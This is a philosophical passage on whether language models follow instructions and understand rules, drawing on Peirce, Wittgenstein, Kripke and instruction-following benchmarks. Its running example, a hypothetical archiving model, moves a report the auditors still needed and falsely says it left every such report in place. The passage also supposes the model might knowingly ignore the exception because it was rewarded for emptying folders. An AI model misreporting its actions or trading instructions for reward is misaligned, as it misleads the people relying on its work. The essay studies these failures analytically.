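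Models that run code while responding have shortened this delay to the time between one command and the next, though the feedback still comes in steps. If the auditors wrote to say they no longer needed anything, the model would keep leaving their reports in place until it checked the letters again. A clerk would do the same, because although he sees the paper in his hand continuously, he knows what the auditors need only from what they write. Continuous coupling therefore can't be necessary for referring to absent things, and tool results answer much of Legg's objection about connection.

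They give less support to her point about accountability. Suppose the auditors' letter listed the inventory report on its last page. The model would then have had an index of what the auditors needed, yet it still wrote that it had left every such report in place. So a model can receive an index that doesn't govern what it writes or does.

### Icons and logical constraint

In the same exchange, Legg explained that models miss the "structural hardness" of icons, by which she means that some features of a structure force others to be a certain way. If someone draws a floor plan with a kitchen north of a hall and the hall north of a study, the plan already shows the kitchen north of the study. Someone describing the same rooms in sentences could still write that the study is north of the kitchen. According to Legg, a language model treats a statement and its negation only as rarely found together,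 not as irrevocably opposed.

The way models choose words partly supports her view. The standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so without further restrictions a contradiction is always a possible continuation. But people can write contradictions too, because logic makes them wrong, not impossible to write. How a model responds after writing a contradiction therefore matters more than whether it can write one.

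Ulysses thought that models are icons, because they encode relations between words much as an algebraic formula does. Legg replied that the patterns of association in a model are symbolic to the extent that they can generalise indefinitely. Even if Ulysses is right, an accurate diagram of language would include the contradictions that people write, so it wouldn't supply the hardness Legg is looking for.

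Tools can supply some of that hardness. Once the model has moved the inventory report out of the folder, a new list of the folder's contents will omit it, whatever the model has said. A program that checks proofs will reject an invalid step. People also rely on paper for reasoning they couldn't do in their heads, and Peirce remarked in 1902 that thoughts came to him through the act of writing, so a model's reliance on tools needn't mean that only the tool is logical. Legg's objection still applies to a model that ignores the checker. Developers also train models on answers that programs can check, which may build some of the constraint into the weights.

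Friedman and Thellefsen (2025), the latter of whom also co-wrote the account of prompts as signs, seem to reverse Legg's verdict in *The Peircean Theory of AI*. They think generative AI can produce meaning through icons and indices but is limited where signs work by general rules and inference, which is where they place symbols and arguments. Both accounts find models weak at logic, but Legg discusses logic under icons, which explains part of the disagreement. Friedman and Thellefsen also use "index" differently, counting user feedback and conversation history as indices, whereas Legg requires a connection with particular objects in the world. The employee's correction arguably meets both definitions, since it is user feedback and the missing report caused her to write it.

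Friedman and Thellefsen treat a model's output as an interpretant that requires no awareness, but they call the process a "simulacrum of genuine semiosis", or an imitation of real interpretation. They argue that the model lacks conscious meaning-making and doesn't truly reflect on its methods of inquiry. The appeal to consciousness is hard to reconcile with their own definition of an interpretant. The argument about reflection is stronger, because reflection resembles the self-control that Peirce required of a habit. They propose a loop in which a system forms a hypothesis, derives its consequences, compares them with new data or feedback, and revises it, though they don't report testing one. A model in such a loop might reread the auditors' letter because the software always makes it do so, like the clerk whose manager checks every file. It would come closer to self-control if it reread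 the letter because it had found its own summaries unreliable.

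## Dispositions and the possibility of error

The clerk and the archiving model both put away a report that the auditors still needed, and the employee calls this a mistake. Anyone who holds a dispositional account has to explain why this is a mistake. If what an interpreter means by a word depends only on what it would do with the word, then it seems that it could never get the word wrong, because whatever it did would fit what it meant.

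### Understanding as a disposition

*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* discusses the traditional analysis, which defines a disposition by a conditional: if a certain thing happened to the object, it would respond in a certain way. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped. The definition needs qualifying, because a fragile glass packed in foam would survive the fall. The analysis still appeals to philosophers who want to explain meaning without hidden mental items, because it mentions only possible events.

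A language model's disposition is the whole set of conditionals of the form "if someone gave the model the context c, it would produce the response r with probability p(r | c)." Because the weights normally stay fixed, these conditionals hold even for contexts that nobody will ever type.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that understanding shows itself in many kinds of performance. Someone who understands chess makes legal moves, but she also notices illegal ones, follows other people's games and can explain a threat to a beginner. Ryle denied that a hidden act of understanding must come before each performance. If a player had to consult a rule before she could move intelligently, she would also have to consult that rule intelligently, and would need another rule to do so. Owens (2014), who argues that Ryle was not a behaviourist, counts dispositions to think and feel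 as well as dispositions to act.

On Ryle's view, whether the model understood "archive" depends on how it moved the files and also on whether it would notice a report that someone else had misfiled, explain why certain reports remain, and ask a question if the letter were unclear.

### Wittgenstein on going on

Ludwig Wittgenstein also attacked the idea of a hidden act, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Sections 138 to 155 discuss understanding something in a flash. One person writes the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another watches and suddenly says that he can go on. The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences were 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may have just thought "that's easy" and written 41. None of these events is the understanding, because the formula might occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and someone else could continue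 the series without it. Wittgenstein advises us not to think of understanding as a mental process at all, and to ask instead in what circumstances we say that someone can go on.

The same goes for a model's chain of thought, since the model could write "leave anything the auditors need" and then move the wrong file.

But Wittgenstein didn't simply replace the inner process with a disposition. In sections 185 to 202 he imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, 1012, and when the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. A second rule for interpreting the first may not help, because he could misinterpret that too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what we call obeying the rule and going against it. This resembles Peirce's claim that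 interpretation ends in a habit, except that Wittgenstein insists that one can go against the rule. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) traces that possibility to training, custom and public criteria of use.

### Quine's two translations

W. V. Quine accepted that meaning can't go beyond dispositions to behave, and concluded that there is less meaning than people suppose. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist tries the word in various situations, finds that the speaker agrees to it when a rabbit is present and not otherwise, and translates it as "rabbit". But "undetached rabbit part" would fit just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are undetached parts of one.

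Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to translate the local words for "same", and he can do so in a way that fits either hypothesis. Quine argued that whole translation manuals could conflict in this way even though each fit all of the speakers' dispositions to speak. He thought there was no further fact about which manual was right.

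We could likewise take "report" in the model's responses to mean "undetached part of a report", and every command it issued would still move the same file. This needn't worry someone who agrees with Peirce that beliefs are the same if they establish the same rule of action, because both readings lead to the same actions. Rival rules that call for different actions are a bigger problem.

### Plus and quus

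Saul Kripke described such rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He presented Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, endorsed neither the argument nor its solution.

Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her she should have answered 5, because until now she has used "plus" to mean a function called quus:

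x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has done fits both functions. For instance, both give 110 for 55 and 55. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what fact about her made it true that she meant plus. He grants her a perfect memory and full access to her own mind, so he isn't asking how she could find out.

A speaker who looks inward may find an image, a distinctive feeling, or an instruction she once gave herself, but the sceptic can interpret each of these in a way that fits quus. Mentalists therefore face the challenge too. Some of them reply that meaning something is a basic kind of fact that can't be explained in other terms. Even if they are right, this doesn't help us decide whether a model means anything by its responses.

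Her dispositions look more promising, since she would have answered 125 even before anyone asked. Kripke gives three reasons why they are not enough.

A person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A function that differs from addition only for those numbers fits her dispositions as well as addition does. Boghossian (1989) explains in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that the difficulty extends beyond arithmetic, since there is no end to the truths about where it would be correct to apply the word "horse".

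People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he means a function for which 28 is the right answer.

A final objection to equating meaning with dispositions is that a disposition concerns what someone will or would do, while meaning bears on what she ought to do. Kripke puts this as a conditional: if she intends to accord with her past meaning of "+", she should answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57. Philosophers disagree about how far meaning is normative. Boghossian takes the claim to be only that meaningful expressions have conditions of correct use. That is enough for the objection, because someone can be disposed to use a word incorrectly.

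### Two rules for the archive

Suppose the auditors' letter is four pages long and mentions the inventory report only on the last page. The employee wants the model to follow the auditors' rule, which is to archive last year's reports except those the auditors need. A rival, the three-page rule, is to archive last year's reports except those mentioned in the first three pages of the letter. Archiving the inventory report breaks the auditors' rule but follows the three-page rule.

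The model has only finitely many dispositions. If its vocabulary has V tokens and its context holds at most N of them, it can receive at most V + V² + … + Vᴺ different contexts. Some nonstandard meaning of "archive" agrees with ours in all of these contexts but requires deleting the reports in any longer one. Because the model can't receive a longer context, none of its dispositions rules out that meaning.

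Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, responds to the problem of finitude by comparing a person's dispositions to the fragility of a glass. A glass would break if someone banged it on a rock on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, the answer a person would accept for enormous numbers is the one she would reach by repeating her procedures enough times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian later objected that the glass would still be the same sort of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. Blackburn's reply works better for a model with tools, which can go through a huge folder a hundred files at a time with the same weights, as a person can add long numbers on paper. But both eventually run out of time and storage.

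Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply quus directly to language models. In their addition experiments, models were almost always right on numbers as long as those in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Many of the six remedies they examined from earlier work extended the range, but none eliminated the collapse. They say the plus/quus problem predicts this. However, Kripke's sceptic makes no prediction about performance, and a model that added correctly at every length tested would leave his challenge unanswered. The collapse does show that a model can succeed throughout its training range without having a procedure that works reliably beyond it.

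The problem of error takes a new form when dispositions are probabilities. Suppose that, with the four-page letter in its context, the model would leave the inventory report in place in 95 runs out of 100 and archive it in the other 5. We would naturally call those 5 runs mistakes, because they depart from what the model usually does. Now suppose the numbers are reversed, perhaps because the model tends to neglect the ends of long letters. The employee will still call archiving the report a mistake, even though the model now usually does it. But someone who infers the model's rule from its most probable responses has to say that the model follows the three-page rule and made a mistake in the 5 runs where it left the report in place, as the auditors needed.

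Low probability doesn't make a response wrong. An accurate report of what the model did can be worded in many ways, and each exact wording may be very improbable. A response is a mistake only if it breaks a rule, and its probability doesn't determine what the rule is.

The employee can use a probability of 0.95 to predict what the model will do, but not to determine what it ought to do. Training can raise the probability to 0.99, but that doesn't settle whether the trainers were rewarding the right response.

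### Ideal and normal conditions

Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, explains why it is circular to say that only the dispositions someone would have under ideal conditions determine meaning. With no fatigue and an unlimited memory, someone who meant plus would answer 125 and someone who meant quus would answer 5, so we can't predict the answer until we know what the person meant. In the same way, a more careful model would leave the inventory report alone only if it was trying to follow the auditors' rule. If it was trying to follow the three-page rule, it would archive the report every time.

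In 2020, Jared Warren tried to avoid this circularity by describing normal conditions without mentioning meaning. On his account, a person means addition if they are disposed to give the sum and their disposition meets three requirements: nothing is interfering with their general cognitive functioning, they give the sum in the overwhelming majority of cases, and the share of other answers approaches zero as they make more attempts.

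Berg's counterexample to the test about repeated attempts is a bent function that works like quus on prime-numbered attempts and like plus on all others. Primes make up 16.8% of the first thousand numbers and about 7.8% of the first million, and their share keeps falling towards zero. So if a speaker always gives the sum, the share of her answers that conflict with the bent function also approaches zero, and Warren's test can't show that she meant plus.

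The question of which conditions are normal arises in practice for models, because developers can adjust the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. A model might almost always leave the inventory report in place at a low temperature and often archive it at a high one, and nothing in its weights determines which setting is normal. Warren appeals to the conditions in which human thinking evolved, so a defender might appeal to the conditions of the model's training. But training favours whatever earned a reward. If the raters never read past the third page, the model's training history would favour the three-page rule.

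David Lewis suggested excluding bent rules because they are less natural. Quaddition, he said, is "worse by a disjunction", since someone following it does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. The three-page rule is arguably less natural than the auditors' rule for a similar reason. But a company could deliberately train a model to read only three pages, and crediting the model with the more natural rule would then be wrong.

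Berg also thinks Warren has misunderstood the task, because Warren tries to screen out errors when he needs to explain what makes something an error. Suppose someone sees cows on a foggy night, takes them for horses and calls them "horses". She means the right thing by the word but has misjudged the animals. Similarly, a model that overlooked the fourth page and a model that took the instruction to concern only three pages might move the same files, but only the second would have misread the instruction. To distinguish them, a dispositional account has to be based on more than which files they move.

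### Dispositions to withdraw an answer

Blackburn points out that people are disposed to withdraw and replace answers as well as give them. He proposes that someone means by "+" the function that fits the answers she would keep after investigation, or would accept after repeating her procedures enough times. Smith means addition if he would check his answer of 28, notice that he forgot to carry the 1, and change it to 38. If he would check carefully and still answer 28, he may mean something else.

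We can use this to test the model by having it reopen the letter after it has archived the inventory report and read to the end. If it would then move the report back, its wider dispositions fit the auditors' rule, and archiving the report was a mistake by a standard that its own conduct supports. If it would read the last page and do nothing, its dispositions fit the three-page rule better.

A model that followed the three-page rule should also show this in Ryle's other kinds of performance, such as approving when a colleague archives such a report and saying that last pages don't count. Blackburn similarly describes a bricklayer who takes "add bricks two at a time" to mean two up to a thousand and four after that. He may react strangely to the foreman long before the thousandth brick, perhaps because he can't carry four at once.

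The model's readiness to accept the user's corrections is weaker evidence. If it would move a report back whenever anyone objected, it would do so even when the employee was wrong about the auditors. Its dispositions would fit a rule of agreeing with whoever spoke last.

*Meaning, mistake and miscalculation* defends a version of Blackburn's proposal that extended dispositions to use a word determine what it applies to. The paper adds second-order dispositions, roughly dispositions to regulate the first ones, to explain how a speaker can intend to use the word that way. It also uses them to distinguish animals and machines whose states have meaning in their own right from those whose states don't. By that test, a model would need some tendency to govern its own use of "archive", which is close to the self-control Peirce required of a habit.

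The proposal also makes it hard to explain why accepting correction is rational. Suppose a woman is stably disposed to call both cows and horses "cows". Berg argues that if those dispositions determine her meaning, she means "cow or horse" and has made no mistake, so it would be irrational for her to change her mind when she learns what cows look like. Blackburn can reply that her readiness to change her mind is one of the dispositions that determine her meaning, so she never meant "cow or horse". But he then has to distinguish new information that corrects her from new information that merely persuades her to use the word differently, which is hard to do without assuming what she meant.

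The proposal therefore explains everyday mistakes better than it answers the sceptic. Blackburn claims only that dispositions can select which function someone means. He doesn't think they explain what it is to be faithful to a rule.

### The community's standard

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke stops looking for a fact about the individual. We say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough and even his wrong answers look like attempts to add. Answering 5 for 68 + 57 would be too bizarre to look like one. The archiving model does well on this test, since it got one report in twelve wrong and people also miss things on the last pages of letters.

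Blackburn objects that a community is in the same position as an individual, because it too has done only finitely many sums, and those sums fit countless functions other than addition. Agreement also doesn't make an answer right, as it can in an orchestra, where a player is wrong because their note clashes with everyone else's chord. If everyone else began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, someone who kept saying 125 would still be right. Likewise, if the whole company agreed that the auditors had finished with the inventory report, the auditors would still need it.

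*A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* accepts the sceptic's conclusion and drops criteria of correctness. It treats meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, as the stability of that speaker's dispositions over time. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly suggests that rules are models of consistencies we observe in behaviour and that interaction brings people's usage closer together. Either view can explain how the employee and the model usually manage to work together. But if correctness is nothing more than agreement, she and the model merely diverged over the inventory report, and she can't say that it got her instruction wrong.

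### Whether the standard can be the model's own

Blackburn describes two physically identical calculating machines. The designers of the first wanted it to add, but a hardware fault makes it compute a bent function. The designers of the second wanted the bent function. The first machine is faulty and the second works perfectly, so the standard of correctness must come from outside the machines. Two companies could similarly train models with identical weights, one trying to make a careful archivist and the other trying to save money by having the model read only three pages. Archiving the inventory report would be a defect in the first company's model but not in the second's.

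Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people can judge a language model's output wrong, but the error is never the model's own mistake, because the model never undertook a commitment that it then failed to meet. When people and models exchange words, only the human receiver enforces correctness, only humans are accountable, and an output has no standing until people take it up. Greater capability wouldn't change this, because it depends on the model's position in a social practice. On this view, even conventions that emerge among interacting models become norms only when people take them up.

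However, a standard can come from outside a person and still apply to him. The clerk didn't invent English or decide what the auditors need, yet the mistake was his. Fenoglio appeals to Kripke's point that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to continue, but this is equally true of an isolated person. The conclusion about models needs a further premise about commitment and accountability, which Fenoglio takes from Robert Brandom's theory of inferential norms, not from the rule-following argument.

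Barman and colleagues make the narrower claim that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test faces only a benchmark, which is a fixed set of cases and judgements about them. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as proof that a model follows a rule. But the contrast doesn't apply to the archiving model, because its user checks its work and objects.

A standard may not even need a community. Blackburn borrows from Michael Dummett the case of a man who has always lived alone on an island, finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it whenever he likes. It is natural to say that he follows principles, whatever anyone else thinks, because he has a technique. He can see when the cube is unsolved and try something else.

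The archiving model would resemble the islander if it compared the folder with the letter unprompted, noticed the inventory report and began reading letters to the end. The islander chose his own aim, whereas the model's would still come from the employee, whose instruction settled what counted as success. But a clerk following the same instruction would also get his aim from her, and he could still use it to correct himself. So getting the standard from the employee doesn't show that the model failed to understand her.

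## Stable responses to instructions

The employee could have written, "Put last year's reports in the archive, apart from those the auditors are still using." A model with the general tendency that Peirce's account requires should treat this as the same instruction. It should also leave the right reports in place when the folder is larger or the letter is longer. A model that has only learned what usually follows certain wordings might do neither. Either model could produce a single correct response, so researchers vary the instruction and check whether the response changes when, and only when, it should.

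### Misleading prompts in 2021

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage entails another. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around each pair of passages, in five categories:

- Instructive templates described the task, for example "Are we justified in saying that…?"
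- Moderately misleading templates described a related task, such as deciding whether the second passage paraphrased the first.
- Extremely misleading templates described an unrelated task, such as deciding whether the first passage was sports news.
- Irrelevant templates put a stray remark between the passages, for example about boiling bonito flakes.
- Null templates added no words at all.

Webson and Pavlick scored each answer by whether it judged entailment correctly, regardless of what the template asked. A model that followed instructions should therefore have done well with the instructive templates and badly with the misleading ones.

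The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, and included the T0 family, already trained on hundreds of prompts. In most experiments, the model first received some solved examples, and it then learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. GPT-3, given 16 examples, did about equally well with every category of template except the null ones. Only T0++, the T0 model trained on the most datasets, distinguished all the categories without examples. Yet it scored 78% both with a proper instruction and with "Is that grammatically correct?" Every passage was grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes each time and scored 52.7%.

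The models did much worse without templates, so they weren't simply ignoring them. Their accuracy also depended on the words they had to answer with. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower if it had to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise, a much bigger effect than changing the category of template had. The words around the passages affected the responses, but often not in the way their meaning would suggest.

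### People given the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people would do badly with both irrelevant and misleading prompts. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* with 504 participants from an online work platform, not counting those excluded for answering implausibly fast. For the misleading prompts, they chose passages on which the prompt's task and the entailment task had opposite answers. One passage explained that male rabbits are bucks and female rabbits are does, and was followed by a sentence saying that a female rabbit is a buck. Someone asked whether the passage and the sentence shared many words should say yes, while someone judging whether the passage entailed the sentence should say no.

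People ignored irrelevant remarks just as the models did. When the prompt contained a remark about Middle English inflections, people answered 79% of the entailment questions correctly, while T0++ and Flan-T5, another instruction-trained model, got 83%, GPT-4 got 75% and GPT-3.5 got 67%. So success with irrelevant prompts doesn't count against a model, because people also look for a sensible task in what they read.

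People and most of the models did respond differently to the misleading prompts. People usually did the task given, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to judge entailment anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but not consistently. When asked whether two passages had the same meaning, it always answered as if asked about entailment.

A small pilot with undergraduates also weakens the 2021 results that involved solved examples. A participant who was asked to judge paraphrases, but was shown after each response the answer the researchers counted as correct, soon switched to judging entailment. A model that does the same after 32 solved examples may be making reasonable use of them. The remaining evidence comes from misleading prompts without examples, and it concerns models that developers have long since replaced.

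### Rewording and negation

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, tested 46 later models on a more ordinary kind of variation. They started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each prompt they made nine variants: three rephrasings, three with an extra requirement that didn't affect the original one, and three with a slightly different requirement or task. A model gets credit for a group of k prompts only if it passes them all:

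reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k prompts, and 0 otherwise

GPT-5 was the most reliable model. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed both the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of the groups, and all ten versions in 78.4%.

Any model that sometimes fails will do worse on this measure as k grows. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all of four prompts 84.6% of the time and all of ten 65.8% of the time. Its actual scores were higher, so its failures must cluster on certain tasks. This is some evidence of a tendency that holds across wordings but is weaker for some kinds of task.

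Small changes to an instruction can still matter a great deal. In a pilot with the small model Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. This was probably because the model couldn't control the length of its text precisely, not because it understood 600 but not 610. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) also reports significant gains in many models from adapting only the linguistic form of the prompt, such as its morphology.

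Negation is a harder test, because a small word should reverse the response. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent models repeated the un-negated answer in 37–71% of cases, such as answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes similar failures with phrases more natural than that question, which few people would ask and in which a reader might take the "not" for a typing error. Models with published weights sometimes completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". For prohibitions, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

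These are serious gaps in generality. Someone who understands "archive" must also be able to respond to "don't archive". If adding "don't" fails to reverse a model's tendency to archive, that tendency is tied to the word "archive" and not to the whole instruction. The employee's wording partly avoids this problem because "leave any the auditors still need" is a positive instruction. If the model left those reports in place when she wrote "leave" but archived them when she wrote "don't archive", its tendency would be narrower than its success with "leave" suggested.

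### Many requirements at once

Users often combine requirements and add new ones as a conversation goes on. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, put between one and three checkable requirements into conversations of four to ten user turns. If vⱼ is 1 when the final response meets requirement j and 0 when it doesn't, the model's result on a task is

pass = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ

so a single failure makes the whole result zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models on these tasks, passed 48.4% of them, and the average was 25.1%. However, the researchers had kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 met every requirement in at least one of eight attempts. Many of the failures therefore concern things that a strong model can do but doesn't do reliably.

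Most models' pass rate with three requirements was about a third of their pass rate with one. At that ratio, a model that passed 41% of tasks with one requirement would pass about 14% with three. If the requirements were independent, it would pass only about 7% (0.41³). So models don't seem to become less likely to meet one requirement just because they receive another, although the researchers' selection of tasks may have removed the hardest combinations.

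Conversation length had no detectable effect between four and ten turns, and models broke early requirements no more often than recent ones. But Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy falls as the conversation grows.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested newer models on drafting documents, with up to 80 requirements per task. In some tasks each requirement applied to one section, for example that it be in German. In others every requirement applied to the whole document. These are the mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, of six of their models:

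| Model | Requirements on single sections | Requirements on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

These scores look much better than those of Xu and colleagues, mainly because a response gets partial credit for each requirement it meets. If a model had a 96% chance of meeting each of 30 requirements, independently of the others, it would meet all 30 in only 29% of its documents. Another language model judged whether some of the requirements were met, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones.

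The strong models did worse when requirements applied to the whole document, even though those tasks had far fewer requirements. Longer documents made little difference. With the most requirements, GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on short outlines and 0.91 on long ones. So its tendency to meet a requirement is fairly stable as the task gets bigger, but it depends on how much of the text the requirement covers.

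Conflicting instructions need separate treatment, because no response can satisfy them all. Xu and colleagues mention IHEval, a benchmark that tests whether models give a developer's standing instructions priority over a user's. Suppose the company has instructed the archiving model never to move anything out of the finance folder, and the employee's reports are in that folder. If the model leaves them there, it hasn't followed her instruction, but it hasn't necessarily misunderstood it. A reply pointing out the conflict would be better evidence that the model had understood both instructions.

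### A definition based on Peirce's maxim

Benchmark scores don't tell us how reliable a system has to be before we should say that it understands. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose an answer. They say understanding is always understanding of some subject, which they represent with four items:

- Q is a set of questions, including natural rephrasings of each question.
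- Δ is a probability distribution over Q, which can reflect how common, important or difficult the questions are.
- A is a set of answers, one of which is "I don't know".
- S is a function that gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous".

A system understands the subject if and only if it meets two conditions:

average of S over questions drawn from Δ ≥ PG

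probability of a ridiculous answer to a question drawn from Δ ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and RID is a much smaller number. One way to choose RID is to require a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. Then (1 − RID)¹⁰⁰ = 0.95, so RID is about 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Ridiculous answers matter because someone who is usually brilliant at arithmetic but occasionally says that 2 + 2 is a fish doesn't seem to understand arithmetic.

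Leyton-Brown and Shoham quote Peirce's maxim in support. They argue that if a concept's meaning lies in its practical effects, then looking inside a system for what understanding "actually is" adds nothing to what we learn from its answers. But the maxim doesn't determine which effects belong to the concept of understanding. Someone could accept the maxim and still count learning from mistakes among those effects, as Peirce's own account of habit suggests. Leyton-Brown and Shoham call their framework static because it concerns a system in a given state. A giant table with a good answer to every question in Q would satisfy their definition, even though it could never revise an answer.

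The definition is restricted to questions because the debate about language models has mostly concerned questions, but we can extend it to instructions by letting A include file movements. S could give the archiving model's response a high score because the model handled eleven of the twelve reports correctly, or a score of 0 because it told the employee something false about a document the auditors needed. Whoever writes S has to decide how to score the response and which rule the model was supposed to follow. The definition therefore assumes a standard of correctness and doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic.

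In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models didn't understand any nontrivial subject. Their standard for understanding includes a passing grade and a limit on ridiculous answers. The passing grade is no longer an obvious obstacle, since GPT-5.5 averages above 0.7 in *LIFT* for both kinds of requirement. The limit on ridiculous answers is much harder to check.

### How many trials it takes

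Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get through them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that would have given it only a 5% chance of doing so:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a more general bound, which reduces to the same formula when there are no failures and gives 0.00299 for 1,000 trials. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, we therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below their limit of about 0.0005 takes almost 6,000. Any failures increase the number of trials needed. Three ridiculous answers in 10,000 trials would put the upper bound at 0.00094, which is above their limit.

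Even if a model gave no ridiculous responses to *LIFT*'s 784 tasks, the upper bound would be 0.0038, more than seven times the limit. Goldstein and colleagues ran each task eight times, but this doesn't give 6,272 independent trials, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Dong and colleagues' ten versions of each prompt aren't independent either, for the same reason. A larger test with 30,000 answers would cost $300,000 if people judged them at ten dollars each, a figure Leyton-Brown and Shoham use, and the developer would have to pay again after retraining the model.

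The bound also covers only the cases that the testers sample. Suppose one auditors' letter in a thousand mentions a needed report only on its last page, and the model always fails on such letters. Testers who drew letters at random would need about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If they suspected that the model neglects last pages, they could write ten such letters in an afternoon. They couldn't use those ten to estimate how often the model fails at work, but they would learn more about its tendency. For an account that depends on what an interpreter would do in improbable circumstances, well-chosen cases can be more informative than thousands of typical ones.

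Leyton-Brown and Shoham think explanations can reduce the number of trials. If a system states the procedure it used, testers can work out what the procedure gives for all the questions it covers and sample only the rest. If half the questions are about multiplication and the system gives its method for multiplying, each remaining question is worth about two of the original ones for estimating the rate of ridiculous answers. This assumes that the system used the method and would use it every time. They want the explanation to be unambiguous, such as program code, because a convincing paragraph isn't enough. The archiving model could write a program that searches every page of a letter for the names of reports, and the employee could run it on old letters. She would learn how the model behaves only if it always used the program.

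### Misunderstanding and non-compliance

A system can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Webson and Pavlick considered this explanation of their results, along with the possibility that the models couldn't do the task. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) argues that a model can comprehend an instruction not to do something and still fail to comply, because the instruction makes the forbidden response less probable, but not improbable enough. This drop in probability is fairly weak evidence of comprehension, since a model could also become less likely to produce a word merely because "not" appeared nearby. Evidence from inside the model may help, as can a wider range of its responses.

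*Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models that were told to answer questions without writing out any reasoning first. With some combinations of model and test, it was very difficult to get compliance, and the models reasoned at length anyway. Where more than 5% of responses broke the instruction, the study reran the test with software that forced the answers into a fixed format. This lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles, and slightly raised its scores on two other tests.

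The models may have violated the instruction without misreading it. Developers reward models for reaching correct answers after long reasoning, and this training may have outweighed a sentence in the prompt. Asking the same models to explain the instruction, or to identify responses that violate it, would help show whether they understood it. If a model wrote three paragraphs of reasoning and then correctly marked another model's three paragraphs as a violation, it would be hard to argue that it didn't know what the instruction ruled out.

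The archiving model may have misunderstood the exception, as the three-page rule would have it, or understood it and overlooked the last page. A third possibility is that it understood the exception, read the whole letter and archived the inventory report anyway, perhaps because its developers had rewarded it for emptying folders. Each explanation predicts different responses in new tests:

| Test | Misunderstood the exception | Overlooked the last page | Understood and didn't comply |
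|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the whole letter and lists the reports that should stay | Omits the inventory report | Includes it | Includes it |
| Reads the whole letter and reviews another system that archived the report | Approves | Objects | Objects |
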